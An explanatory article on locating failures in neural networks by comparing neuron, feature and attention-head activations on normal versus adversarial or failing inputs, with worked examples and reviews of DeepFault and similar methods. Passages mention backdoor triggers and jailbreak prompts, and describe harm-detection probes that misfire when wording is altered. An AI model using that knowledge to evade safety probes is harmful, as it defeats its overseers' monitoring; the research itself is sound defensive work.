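# Locating failures in a deep network by comparing its neurons and connections on normal and abnormal inputs

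## The neurons, connections and inputs that are compared

A deep neural network is a program that learns from examples to do a task, such as naming the animal in a photograph or continuing a piece of text. It consists of many small computing units, called neurons, arranged in layers. When a network fails on some inputs, researchers can look for the source of the failure by comparing how the network's parts respond to inputs it handles correctly (normal inputs) and inputs where it fails (abnormal inputs). The parts that respond differently are possible sources of the failure. Identifying the layer, neuron, connection or path where the failure arises is called localization.

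*Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) examines a case of this kind. ResNet101, an image classifier with 101 layers, correctly labeled 96.3% of the normal photographs in the test. Its accuracy fell to 0.9% on adversarial examples, which are copies of the photographs slightly changed to cause errors. For example, it classified a photograph of a panda correctly but classified the altered copy as a guenon, a kind of monkey, although a person sees the same panda in both. The network's processing of the two images must diverge somewhere between the pixels and the label.

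To locate the failure, a machine-learning expert working with the team compared the network's responses to eleven normal panda images and their altered copies, layer by layer. In the early layers, the responses to original and copy were nearly identical, with a similarity close to 1.0. At a later layer, which the team calls a "diverging point", the similarity dropped sharply, and it kept falling towards 0 in the layers after that. The largest difference at the diverging point was in a group of neurons that respond to a black patch resembling a panda's ear. These neurons responded to the originals but not to the copies. In the next layer, the responses of neurons that detect a whole panda face also differed.

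That explains why the network did not label the picture a panda, but not why it labelled it a monkey. So the expert also compared the altered copy with photographs of real monkeys. He found that neurons for a monkey's face responded strongly to the picture's top right corner, where a dark strip ran between two bright ones, much as on a guenon's face. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one person's interpretation of the images, and he did not switch the neurons off to see whether the label changed. VGG-16, an older classifier, showed no such clean break. It labelled the same altered panda a beagle, but no layer stood out as the point where its responses to the picture merged with its responses to real beagles.

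### A calculation with three neurons

A neuron receives numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. A connection is the weighted link from one neuron's output to another neuron; some papers call it a synapse or an edge. The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the classifier picks the class with the highest logit. With two classes, a single logit is enough, and its sign determines the class.

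A small example network has two pixels as input and two neurons, A and B, in its middle layer. A multiplies the first pixel by +4 and the second by −4, B multiplies them by −4 and +4, and each neuron adds its two products. Both then apply ReLU, the most common activation function, which replaces a negative sum with zero. Neuron C subtracts B's activation and a fixed 0.1 from A's activation. The result is the logit, and the network answers "panda" if it is above zero and "monkey" if it is below.

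| | Normal run | Altered run |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.54 and 0.56 |
| Activation of A | 0.40 | 0 (sum was −0.08) |
| Activation of B | 0 (sum was −0.40) | 0.08 |
| Logit from C | 0.40 − 0 − 0.10 = 0.30 | 0 − 0.08 − 0.10 = −0.18 |
| Answer | panda | monkey |

The logit fell by 0.48, of which 0.40 came through the connection from A to C and 0.08 through the one from B to C. Both middle neurons responded differently, so both are candidates. Restoring A's old activation of 0.40 in the altered run raises the logit to 0.22, which changes the output back to panda. Restoring B's old activation instead raises the logit only to −0.10, so the output is still monkey.

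Each pixel moved by only 0.06 here, and in a real image the changes can be far smaller. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why they can still matter. If a neuron has *n* inputs with weights of average size *m*, and every input shifts by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises its weighted sum, the sum grows by ε × *m* × *n*. With 100,000 inputs, weights of average size 0.01 and a shift of 0.007, the sum grows by 7. This makes localization harder, because the change can arrive through 100,000 connections, each carrying a negligible share of it.

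The comparison is also hard to scale, since a single layer of a large image classifier may hold more than a million neurons. Liu and colleagues therefore compared feature maps, of which a layer has at most thousands. A feature map is a set of neurons that share the same weights and so respond to the same pattern at different positions in the image.

### Attention heads and features

Language models have neurons and connections, but researchers often compare two other units, one of which is the attention head. A language model splits its text into words or pieces of words and keeps a list of numbers for each. An attention head moves information between these lists. For each word, it computes how much weight to give each earlier word, then adds information from those words in proportion. In "the panda ate because it was hungry", a head might carry information from "panda" to "it". A comparison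 can show that a head draws on one word when the model answers correctly and a different word when it does not.

The other unit is a direction, which is a fixed mixture of neurons. If a direction takes 0.6 of one neuron and 0.8 of another, activations of 3 and 4 give a reading of 5. Researchers use directions because single neurons are often hard to interpret. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the images that most strongly activated a given neuron in an image classifier, and the images that scored highest on a random direction. Both collections looked equally coherent, so the researchers concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole and not in individual neurons. They compared the images only by eye, but the idea of reading directions instead of neurons has lasted.

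A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns many directions in the space of activations, and learns to rebuild any list of activations from only a few of them. Each direction is called a feature, and tends to respond to one recognizable thing, such as a particular city or a polite refusal. Researchers can compare features across runs just as they compare neurons, but the comparison will miss anything for which the autoencoder learned no direction.

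### What counts as an abnormal input

*A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) adopts an engineering definition of failure as an incident in which the delivered service deviates from the correct service. In AI systems, such failures include text that is wrong in meaning. The correct service depends on the kind of input.

| Abnormal input | Example | Failure |
|---|---|---|
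| Adversarial example | The altered panda | The label changes although a person sees the same object |
| Naturally misclassified image | A handwritten 6 that the network labels 5 | The label is wrong although nobody tampered with the image |
| Out-of-distribution input, unlike anything in the training data | A chest X-ray given to an animal classifier | The network gives a confident label where none fits |
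| Triggered input | A photograph containing the trigger of a backdoor, a fault someone planted in training | The output the planter chose replaces the correct one |
| Jailbreak prompt | A harmful request in wording that gets round the model's training to refuse | The model complies |
| Question answered falsely | A factual question with a known answer | The model states something untrue |

Adversarial examples offer the closest comparison, since each differs only slightly from a normal input. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines them by the small distance between the altered and original input, much as Szegedy and colleagues did when they introduced the term. The size of the change does not explain the failure, though. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a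 network still classified 51% correctly. It classified none correctly when the changes were much smaller but deliberate.

A naturally misread digit has no such counterpart. The nearest normal input is another 6 in someone else's handwriting, and the two will produce many differences unrelated to the error.

Whether a reply to a jailbreak prompt is correct depends on policy. The reply may be fluent and accurate, and count as a failure only because the developers trained the model to refuse. When a model answers falsely because the fact was missing from its training data, there is no place inside the model where the right answer was lost, so searching for one can only mislead.

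### Passing and failing runs in software

The idea of comparing good and bad runs comes from debugging. *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (de Souza, Chaim and Kon, 2016) surveys its history, including "execution dices", the pieces of code that a failing test used and a passing test did not. Spectrum-based methods use a spectrum, a record of which parts of a program ran during each test.

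*A practical evaluation of spectrum-based fault localization* (Abreu, Zoeteweij and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a function that should sort fractions but, because of a bug, swaps only their numerators. Given 3/1, 2/2, 4/3, 1/4, it returns 1/1, 2/2, 4/3, 3/4. It sorts five other test lists correctly. Every block of code ran in the failing test, but the buggy block ran in only two passing tests, while every other block ran in at least three. The buggy block therefore ranks first, because its activity matches the failure most closely. In one of the passing tests the bug corrupted the data, but later swaps happened to cancel the error. On a benchmark of real programs the method ruled out over 80% of the code on average, but Abreu and colleagues call its accuracy inherently limited because it relies on statistical coincidence.

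Delta debugging looks for the causes of a failure by experiment, rather than relying on what coincides with it. Zeller (2002), in *Isolating Cause-Effect Chains from Computer Programs*, started from a short C program that crashed a compiler. His algorithm repeatedly deleted pieces of the program and retested it, and needed 21 tests to narrow the cause to the characters "+1.0". He then ran the compiler on the program with and without those characters, stopped both runs at the same point, and copied values from the failing run's memory into the passing run. If the passing run then crashed, the copied values were a cause of the crash. Many differences between the runs turned out not to matter. Copying a memory address could also crash the compiler immediately for an unrelated reason, because an address from one run was meaningless in the other.

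Once two runs begin to differ, differences tend to appear throughout them. Cleve and Zeller, in *Locating Causes of Program Failures*, therefore looked for the moments when a new variable starts to be a cause of the failure. The diverging layer in the panda case marks a similar point, although Liu and colleagues established only that the activations differed there.

*MODE* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2018) applied the approach to networks. One of its digit classifiers was right 88% of the time overall but only 74% of the time on the digit 5. For a fault of this kind, the method measures how much each neuron matters when the network correctly outputs "5" and when it wrongly outputs "5", then subtracts one measurement from the other. *DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) adapted the spectrum. It treats a neuron as having run if its activation exceeds a threshold, counts how often that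 happens in right and wrong decisions, and uses the counts to compute a suspiciousness score, which ranks neurons by how closely their activity tracks the network's failures.

### Where the analogy is weak

A program skips some of its code on any given test, but a network computes every neuron on every input, so researchers have to choose a threshold that defines when a neuron is "active".

A network also has no faulty line of code to find, because its behaviour lies in its weights. Ma and colleagues write that misbehaviour usually involves a large set of neurons. They thought it impossible to correct weights directly, the way a programmer patches code, so they retrained the network on selected inputs. Eniser and colleagues likewise see limited value in finding one defective neuron, and their method returns a list of the most suspicious ones.

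*Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) argues that a wrong label need not mean a network has a bug, because no trained model can guarantee perfect accuracy. In software, by contrast, "failures always involve a fault", according to Abreu and colleagues. Ma and colleagues say a model has a bug if its accuracy on some label is lower than it would have been with ideal training data. Since nobody can compute that ideal accuracy, they count any improvement as a fix. This definition is workable, but because it depends on an accuracy rate, a single misread digit cannot show that a model has a bug.

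Zeller separates causes from defects even in ordinary programs. If changing the input makes a failure disappear, the input was a cause of the failure, but it may still be legitimate. To call something a defect, one must know what the correct program looks like. Nobody knows the correct weights of a network, so comparison can at best find causes. There may also be several equally good places to intervene. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (2024) makes this point about the programs that build and train networks, where earlier evaluations had accepted only one repair per fault as correct. There are presumably even more options among a network's millions of adjustable weights.

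### The procedure in four steps

Methods differ a good deal in what they measure, but most follow the same order.

1. Choose the inputs. The researcher needs abnormal inputs that share one kind of failure, and normal inputs that resemble them in other respects. The expert in the panda case used eleven pairs because the responses to one photograph may not be typical: a close-up of a panda's face activates nothing that responds to its body.
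2. Record the responses. The network runs on every input with its weights fixed, and the researcher stores the activations of the neurons, feature maps, attention heads or features under study. For a connection, the quantity to store is the activation that enters it multiplied by its weight.
3. Score the differences. The score may be a plain subtraction of average activations, a measure of similarity between whole layers, or a suspiciousness score. The result is a ranking of candidates.
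4. Test the candidates. The researcher interferes with a candidate during a run and watches the output, either by switching the part off (ablation) or by copying in its activations from another run (activation patching). In the three-neuron network, A and B both reach this step, and only A survives it.

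## Choosing the inputs to compare

The meaning of a difference in activation depends on which inputs the researcher compared. A matched pair is one input before and after a change. A two-group comparison uses many inputs that the network gets right and many that it gets wrong on the same task. A three-way comparison uses an original input, an altered copy, and a real example of the class that the network wrongly assigns to the copy.

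### Pairs and groups

For a matched pair, the score of a neuron is a subtraction. If *x* is the original input, *x′* the altered copy, and a(*x*) the neuron's activation on *x*, the difference is

Δ = a(*x′*) − a(*x*)

A positive Δ means that the neuron was more active on the altered copy. The alteration must have caused the difference, since the two inputs are otherwise identical, but the difference may be unrelated to the error. *Explainable Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks Using Activation Profiles* (2021) describes a handwritten 0 and a copy altered to favour the label 9. In four units of one layer, the change from original to copy followed the same pattern as the average difference between real 0s and real 9s. Three other units also changed a lot, but with no apparent effect on the choice between the two digits. A ranking by Δ alone would list all seven units as candidates.

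Failures that occur naturally have no altered partner, so researchers compare averages over groups. A gap between two averages is hard to judge by itself, because some neurons vary much more than others from input to input. The standardized mean difference therefore divides the gap by the typical spread:

d = (mean on failures − mean on successes) / s

Cohen's d is the difference between a neuron's average activation on failures and on successes, divided by the pooled standard deviation s, which combines the spread within the two groups. If a neuron averages 5 on failures and 3 on successes, and s is 2, then d is 1 and the groups overlap heavily. If s is 0.5, then d is 4 and they hardly overlap. Researchers commonly treat values above 0.8 as large.

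This design suits language models, where researchers use it to look for "hallucination neurons" that distinguish false answers from correct ones. However, the two groups may also differ in wording, length or subject, and any of these differences can produce a large d.

### Comparing an altered cat with real dogs

Suppose someone alters a photograph of a cat so that a classifier labels it a dog. The table shows invented activations for three neurons.

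| Neuron responds to | Original cat | Altered cat | Average real dog | Altered minus original | Altered minus dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat ears | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Dog snouts | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | +0.7 | 0 |
| Fish scales | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | +0.7 | +0.7 |

The snout neuron and the scale neuron look equally suspicious in the matched pair, but a comparison with real dogs distinguishes them. The snout neuron is as active on the altered input as it is on any dog, so it helps to explain the label, but it may only be passing on an error from an earlier layer. The scale neuron is normally inactive on both cats and dogs, so it is a better candidate for where the alteration takes effect, although nobody has tested this by switching it off.

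Both kinds of neuron occur in real networks. When VGG-16 labelled an altered panda a beagle, Liu and colleagues found a feature map that responded strongly both to the altered panda and to real beagles. The expert concluded that it had led the network to detect a black nose in the altered image. That feature map resembles the snout neuron.

*Bluff* (Das, Park and colleagues, 2020) sorts the feature maps of InceptionV1, an image classifier, by whether they rank among the most active for the original class, for the wrongly predicted class, for both, or only for altered images. It scores each feature map by its median activity over a set of images, so it compares groups of images. When the network labelled altered photographs of diamondback snakes as vine snakes, the feature maps ranked as active only for altered images included some that respond to blue things, such as blue birds. Vine snakes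 are green, so a resemblance to vine snakes does not explain this response. However, the tool keeps only the ten highest-ranking feature maps per layer for each class, so one that ranks eleventh for vine snakes could appear to respond only to altered images.

An altered image can also produce unusual activations overall. Park, Hohman and Chau (2019), in *NeuralDivergence*, changed one pixel of a cat photograph so that VGG-16 labelled it a dog. The altered image's activations in the network's last two layers differed markedly from those of most real dog images, while the original's were typical of cats. The researchers tested only one image and judged the difference from a chart.

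### Four hundred three-way comparisons

*Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network* (Lyu, Pang and Wang, 2024) used 400 groups of images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each group held an original photograph, an adversarial copy of it, and a real photograph from the class the network assigned to the copy. In one group, the network labelled the altered photograph of a deer an airplane, so the third image was an airplane. The network, a VGG-16, classified 83% of normal images correctly.

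The researchers followed each pixel's influence forward through 18 layers and noted which feature maps it reached most strongly. (Effective paths, the smallest sets of neurons and connections behind a prediction, are instead traced from the output.) For each feature map, they then calculated the share of the image's pixels whose influence went mainly to that map. The 18 layers contain 5,696 feature maps, so each image yielded a list of 5,696 shares. The researchers compared two images by measuring the distance between their lists.

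In the deer example, the altered image's strongest routes moved away from the original's and towards the airplane's in the deeper layers. Over all 400 groups, though, the altered images were farther from real members of the predicted class than the unaltered originals were. This counts against the explanation that the network processes altered images just as it processes real members of the class it predicts.

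The three average distances (original to copy, original to real, copy to real) were not all equal according to a statistical test, which gave a value of 98.7 against a threshold of 3.0. The reason for the difference cannot be determined from this test. Each group contained only one real member of the predicted class, which might have been unusual. No group included a copy with random noise, so any disturbance of the same size might have moved the deer just as far from the airplanes.

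*Can the state of relevant neurons in a deep neural networks serve* (2020) reports a conflicting result. It compares the activations of all internal neurons in a DenseNet, a different image classifier, on 1,000 normal and 1,000 adversarial CIFAR-10 images. The activations for adversarial images were closer to the average for the class the network wrongly predicted than to the averages for other classes. The results may differ because this study compared activations with a class average, while the earlier one compared areas of the image with a single photograph. Until someone runs both measurements on the same network, it is unclear how closely an adversarial image resembles the class it is mistaken for.

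### Adversarial changes and random noise

A layer may respond differently to an adversarial image simply because the pixels changed. In *NoiseCAM*, Tan, Renkhoff and colleagues (2023) tested this on VGG-16 with 5,000 photographs, and found adversarial copies for 48% of them. For each adversarial copy, they made a second copy by adding random Gaussian noise to the original photograph, with the same mean and standard deviation as the adversarial change to the pixels. At every layer, they computed a heatmap of the image regions that mattered most to the classification, and measured how similar each changed copy's heatmap was to the original's.

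Noise and adversarial perturbations both altered the heatmaps, but the adversarial perturbations altered them more, and the effect was generally larger in deeper layers. The first layer of the network's fifth block was sensitive to both, so without the noisy copies, its whole response would have looked like an effect of the attack.

In *Exploring Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks*, Renkhoff, Tan and colleagues (2023) then counted a layer as "compromised" if its heatmap changed more than the median change under random noise. Adversarial images compromised a layer in roughly 40% to 80% of cases, depending on the strength of the perturbation. Half of all noisy images exceed the median by definition, so a rate of 80% is evidence that the attack affected the layer, but 40% is not. Some adversarial images misled the network even though few or no layers crossed the threshold, so the heatmaps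 evidently miss some of what goes wrong. The researchers also found the size of the deviation unreliable for detecting adversarial images.

The noise control rules out the possibility that a layer reacts equally to any disturbance of that size. The layer could still be reacting to patterned disturbances in general, which the control doesn't test because Gaussian noise is spread evenly over the image, while adversarial perturbations tend to form clusters.

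An attacked input that keeps its correct label is a closer match to a successfully attacked input than a clean one is. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) describes a classifier of cats, dogs and birds. When an attack changed the label from "cat" to "dog", activity fell in the neurons important for cats and rose in those important for dogs. Unsuccessful attacks lowered activity in both groups. Activity in the cat neurons therefore fell either way, and only the rise in the dog neurons accompanied the error.

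### The word "keys" in GPT-2 small

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, compared successes and failures at indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. For example, given "When Ann and Tom went to the park, Ann gave a book to", the model should continue with "Tom". They generated 300 such prompts by combining 29 names, eight places, eight objects and four sentence patterns. The model completed 239 correctly and failed on 61.

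For each prompt, they recorded the activations entering layer 8 and used a sparse autoencoder to convert them into 24,576 features. They averaged each feature over the prompt's last three tokens, then calculated its d between failures and successes. After a correction for the number of features tested, 146 features differed significantly, and 105 had an absolute d above 0.8.

Feature 17,491 came first, with a d of 2.93. It was about 56 times more active on failures than on successes, averaging 10.28 and 0.18 respectively. Its catalogue description, written by a language model, was about cryptographic keys, and one of the eight objects in the prompts was "the keys".

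The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts that mentioned the keys (93.3%), but on only 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). The feature was active in 42 failed prompts and 3 successful ones, the same split as in the keys prompts, and it was almost inactive on the other objects. It therefore tracked the word "keys" rather than failure itself.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi had at first suspected a fault inside the model. On this reading, "keys" activated a feature for encryption keys, which then interfered with the choice of name. They ran several tests of the idea:

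- They switched the feature off in the 45 keys prompts. If it caused the failures, accuracy should have risen, but it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, which is one fewer correct answer.
- They trained a simple classifier to predict failure from the 768 raw activations, without the autoencoder. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.929. A classifier that used the 100 highest-ranked features scored 0.927, so the features made the signal easier to name but no easier to predict from.
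- They generated the prompts with five different random seeds. The failure rate on keys prompts stayed between 75% and 93.3%, but feature 17,491 ranked first in only one of the five runs.
- They repeated the analysis without the keys prompts. Only 5 features were still significant, compared with 146 before, and the largest d fell from 2.93 to about 1.40.

The comparison had found a difference between the prompts but had not located a fault in the network, and the authors withdrew their first explanation. They note that the cause might lie in an earlier layer or in several features acting together, because they switched off only one feature at one layer.

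The double meaning of "keys" explains why a feature for cryptography was active in sentences about ordinary keys, but whether it also explains the wrong answers is unknown. Part of the effect may come from the scoring, which counted every first word except the expected name as a failure. For example, a model that continued "gave the keys to" with "the driver" would fail without confusing any names.

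Changing a single object in the prompt has a large, reliable effect on the failure rate. This is useful for testing the model, even though it does not identify which part of the model causes the failures.

### Controls for a sound comparison

In the GPT-2 study, matching the inputs by wording or content would have meant comparing keys prompts that failed with keys prompts that succeeded, but only three succeeded.

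*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading unmatched wording can be. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and the probes reached over 98% accuracy. GPT-4o then made the harmful requests harmless while keeping their grammar and length, for example by changing a question about making a bomb to one about making bread. The probes still labelled most of these requests harmful, and their accuracy fell to between 8% and 37%. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless content, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100% in the combinations tested. The probes had learned to recognize phrasing typical of the harmful datasets, and a neuron that seems to detect harm may be responding to that phrasing too.

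When the abnormal inputs are altered copies of normal ones, the comparison also needs copies with a harmless change of the same size. For images, this means adding random noise with the same mean and spread as the perturbation, and ideally including some failed attacks. For text, one ordinary word can be swapped for another. In the GPT-2 study, the failure rate for the seven objects other than the keys ranged from 0% to 16.2%, which gives an idea of how much changing the object matters in general.

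**Held-out inputs.** Researchers should choose their candidates on one set of inputs and measure them on another. Otherwise the highest-ranked neuron will look better than it is, because its rank partly reflects chance features of the inputs used to choose it. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked their features on all 300 trials and then tested the top 100 on portions of the same trials, so the score for those 100 is probably too high. Their result for the raw activations avoids this problem because it involved no ranking.

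Testing on held-out inputs from the same source may not show whether a probe works on inputs from elsewhere. One of Wang and colleagues' probes, trained on activations from Llama 3.1 70B, scored 99.4% on held-out requests from its own datasets but recognized only 0.5% of harmful requests from a different dataset.

**Correction for testing many neurons.** If a researcher tests 24,576 features that have no connection with failure, and accepts any result whose probability of arising by chance is 5% or lower, about 1,229 will pass. The Holm correction, which the GPT-2 study used, sorts the results from strongest to weakest. It requires the strongest to have a probability below 0.05 divided by 24,576 (about two in a million), the next below 0.05 divided by 24,575, and so on until one fails. This keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%. The correction does not protect against confounds,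 and feature 17,491 passed easily because its response to "keys" was real.

A broader check is to run the entire analysis where there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis without correction for multiple tests found brain regions that appeared to respond to human emotions. For a neural network, the equivalent is to shuffle the labels "failed" and "succeeded" at random, or to replace the network's weights with random ones, and repeat the search. If B such runs produce k results at least as strong as the real one, the probability of a result this strong by chance is estimated as

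p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 20 runs, none of which matches the real result, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

The paper applies this test to BERT, an older language model, with probes that predict whether a film review is positive. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

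## Scoring single neurons

Once a network has run on both groups of inputs, the next step is to score its neurons. DeepFault, which counts a neuron as active when its activation exceeds a fixed threshold, starts from four totals for each neuron. Eniser and colleagues call them the neuron's hit spectrum:

- AF, the inputs on which the neuron was active and the network failed
- AS, the inputs on which the neuron was active and the network succeeded
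- NF, the inputs on which the neuron was inactive and the network failed
- NS, the inputs on which the neuron was inactive and the network succeeded

Three formulas from software debugging turn these counts into a suspiciousness score. In these formulas, F is the total number of failures (AF + NF) and S is the total number of successes (AS + NS).

Tarantula = (AF / F) / (AF / F + AS / S)

Ochiai = AF / √(F × (AF + AS))

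DStar = AF³ / (AS + NF)

DStar, often written D*, allows other exponents, but Eniser and colleagues used 3.

### Why the formulas disagree

Suppose a network gets 80 inputs right and 20 wrong. Neuron A is active on 16 of the failures and 20 of the successes. Neuron B is active on only 5 failures and 1 success. Neuron C is active on every input, so its activity carries no information about failure.

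| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active on failures (of 20) | 16 | 5 | 20 |
| Active on successes (of 80) | 20 | 1 | 80 |
| Tarantula | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Ochiai | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| DStar | 171 | 8 | 100 |

Tarantula ranks B first, even though B was inactive on most of the failures, because the score depends only on the ratio of two rates. B is active on 25% of failures and 1.25% of successes, a ratio of 20 to 1, while A's rates of 80% and 25% give a ratio of 3.2 to 1. A neuron active on a single failure and no successes would get the maximum score of 1.

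Ochiai does account for missed failures. Its square is the share of failures on which the neuron was active, multiplied by the share of the neuron's active runs that were failures. This is 0.80 × 0.44 = 0.36 for A and 0.25 × 0.83 = 0.21 for B. B scores lower, even though a larger share of its active runs were failures, because it was active on too few of the failures.

DStar penalizes B for the same reason, since the 15 failures that B missed are added to the denominator. Even without the exponent, A would score higher than B, at 0.67 against 0.31. Cubing AF increases the ratio of A's score to B's from about 2 to about 22, and it also raises the score of C, the uninformative neuron, far above B's.

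The more useful ranking depends on the fault. If the network fails for several unrelated reasons, B may isolate one of them. If most of the failures have a common source, A is the better candidate. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* also found disagreement between formulas in real networks. Ochiai and a related formula, Barinel, often agreed with each other, while Tarantula flagged a different set of neurons.

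The formulas can also score things other than neurons. *VoxelSBFL* (2026) applies them to small cubes of a robot's workspace and counts how often the robot's tool passed through each cube in successful and failed attempts at a task.

### DeepFault's test on six networks

Eniser and colleagues tested the scores on three networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and three trained on CIFAR-10. The MNIST networks correctly classified 95% to 96.6% of test images, and the CIFAR-10 networks 70% to 76%. After ranking the neurons, they took images that the network classified correctly and altered them slightly to raise the activations of the highest-ranked neurons. If those neurons mattered, the network should make more mistakes on these images than on images altered to target randomly chosen neurons.

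The table gives the share of altered images that some of the networks still classified correctly. Before the alteration it was 100% by design.

| Network | Neurons targeted | Tarantula | Ochiai | DStar | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers of 30 neurons | 1 | 26% | 16% | 20% | 59% |
| MNIST, 5 layers of 30 neurons | 10 | 23% | 20% | 23% | 75% |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 25 neurons | 1 | 30% | 20% | 50% | 49% |
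| MNIST, 6 layers of 25 neurons | 10 | 40% | 23% | 26% | 86% |
| MNIST, 8 layers of 20 neurons | 1 | 16% | 10% | 13% | 39% |
| MNIST, 8 layers of 20 neurons | 10 | 13% | 13% | 13% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers of 128 neurons | 10 | 20% | 16% | 90% | 79% |

Each result for a formula is based on 100 images, so a difference of a few points between two formulas means little. The gap between the formulas and random choice is much larger on the digits, and Eniser and colleagues matched the random neurons to the suspicious ones by layer, so depth alone does not explain that gap. Tarantula and Ochiai differed significantly from random choice on all six networks.

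DStar did so only on the digits. On the CIFAR-10 network in the table, it left 90% of the images correctly classified, compared with 79% for random neurons. Eniser and colleagues point out that DStar chose mostly early-layer neurons on another CIFAR-10 network, and that these neurons have less influence on the final decision.

The DStar formula may be part of the problem. Suppose a network fails on F inputs and succeeds on S, and one neuron is always active while another is active on half of the failures and no successes. DStar scores the always-active neuron F³/S and the selective one F²/4, so it ranks the always-active neuron higher whenever the network fails on more than 20% of inputs, even though that neuron is uninformative. The three CIFAR-10 networks failed on 24% to 30%, and the digit networks on 5% or less. Tarantula always ranks the selective neuron higher, and Ochiai does so until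 the failure rate reaches 50%. This explanation fits the pattern of results, but it is only a guess from the arithmetic, because Eniser and colleagues left the cause to future work.

### Influence and defect

Eniser and colleagues conclude from the drop in accuracy that the suspicious neurons' weights are "insufficiently trained", but the experiment shows only that raising these neurons' activations changes the output. Raising the activations of well-trained neurons can also change the output.

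Suppose a digit network has a neuron that responds to a closed loop at the top of a digit, and its activation counts in favour of the label 9. When someone writes a 4 whose top nearly closes, the neuron responds and the network labels the picture 9. DeepFault scores neurons separately for each class. Among pictures of 4s, this neuron is active on many failures and few successes, so it ranks as highly suspicious. Altering a well-written 4 to raise the neuron's activation also pushes the label towards 9. Both happen even though the neuron detects loops correctly. The fault might lie in a different neuron that should have detected the open top but did not, and DeepFault would give that neuron a low score because it was inactive when the network failed.

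The random neurons make the same point. Raising one random neuron in the smallest-layered digit network left only 39% of images correctly classified, and nobody would conclude that a neuron picked at random is defective. (Ten random neurons had less effect than one, possibly because the changes that raise some of them lower others.)

To show that the weights cause the failures, a researcher would have to change the weights and find that the failures stop and no new ones appear.

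### Measuring how far a neuron shifts

Counting throws away the size of the response. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, kept it. They ran a network on N normal images *x* and an adversarial copy *x′* of each, and defined a neuron's sensitivity as the average size of the change in its activation:

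sensitivity = (1/N) × Σ |a(*x*) − a(*x′*)|

Their "neurons" are feature maps, so the bars stand for the sum of the changes at every position in the map. Taking absolute values before averaging stops opposite changes from cancelling. A neuron that rises by 3 on one image and falls by 3 on another has an average difference of 0 but a sensitivity of 3. However, the score no longer shows the direction of the change.

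Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary VGG-16, trained on CIFAR-10, with one trained adversarially, meaning that its training data included adversarial examples. Under a standard attack, the ordinary network classified no images correctly and the adversarially trained one classified 46% correctly, though its accuracy on normal images was lower (85% compared with 89%). In every layer the researchers plotted, almost all of the adversarially trained network's neurons were less sensitive than the ordinary network's, and the difference was largest among the most sensitive 10%.

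They take this as evidence that sensitive neurons cause the failures, but lower sensitivity would accompany better robustness whichever neurons were responsible. A network that keeps its answer when the image changes has a stable output, so the layers that feed the output tend to be stable too.

A second comparison, with fog added to the images, is harder to interpret. In most layers, the adversarially trained network was more sensitive to fog than the ordinary one. Zhang and colleagues say this confirms the link between sensitivity and robustness. For that to be true, the adversarially trained network would have to be less accurate in fog, but they report an accuracy of 55.64% for it and 33.64% for the ordinary network. Either the two numbers are swapped or the result counts against their claim.

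The suppression test, which multiplied the outputs of the most sensitive 10% of neurons by a factor below 1, is more informative. As the factor fell to about 0.85, the network resisted the attack better, but its accuracy on normal images dropped sharply. At about 0.7, both robustness and accuracy collapsed. The neurons that carried the adversarial change were therefore also necessary for accuracy on normal images.

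The meaning of a high sensitivity score depends on the neuron's depth. In VGG-16's early layers, the most sensitive neurons were largely the same for all ten of the attack's target labels. In later layers they differed by label, and in the final layer the most sensitive neuron was the target label's logit. A high score near the output may therefore only reflect the label the network predicts.

### Weighting the shift

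A large shift has little effect if the neuron's outgoing weight is small. *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) therefore multiplies each activation by the weight that carries it to the logit. A neuron that shifts by 5 with a weight of 0.01 changes the logit by 0.05, while one that shifts by 0.5 with a weight of 1 changes it by 0.5. Ranking by raw shift would put the first neuron higher, although the second has ten times the effect.

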